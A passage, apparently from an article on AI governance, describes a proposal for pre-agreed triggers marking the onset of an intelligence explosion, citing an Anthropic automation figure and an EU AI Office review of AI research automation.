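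Another of their proposals resembles South Korea's emergency procedure for tests. Governments and companies could agree in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI systems doing half of machine learning researchers' work, and on what should happen then. They wouldn't have to debate whether the situation was serious while it was getting worse.

Anthropic's 26% figure for August measures something slightly different, but it suggests that a trigger of this kind might not be far off. Regulators are starting to follow the subject. On 16 November, the EU's AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). To use a trigger, regulators would need a measure that someone outside the companies can check, updated often enough for them to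 notice when the threshold is crossed.
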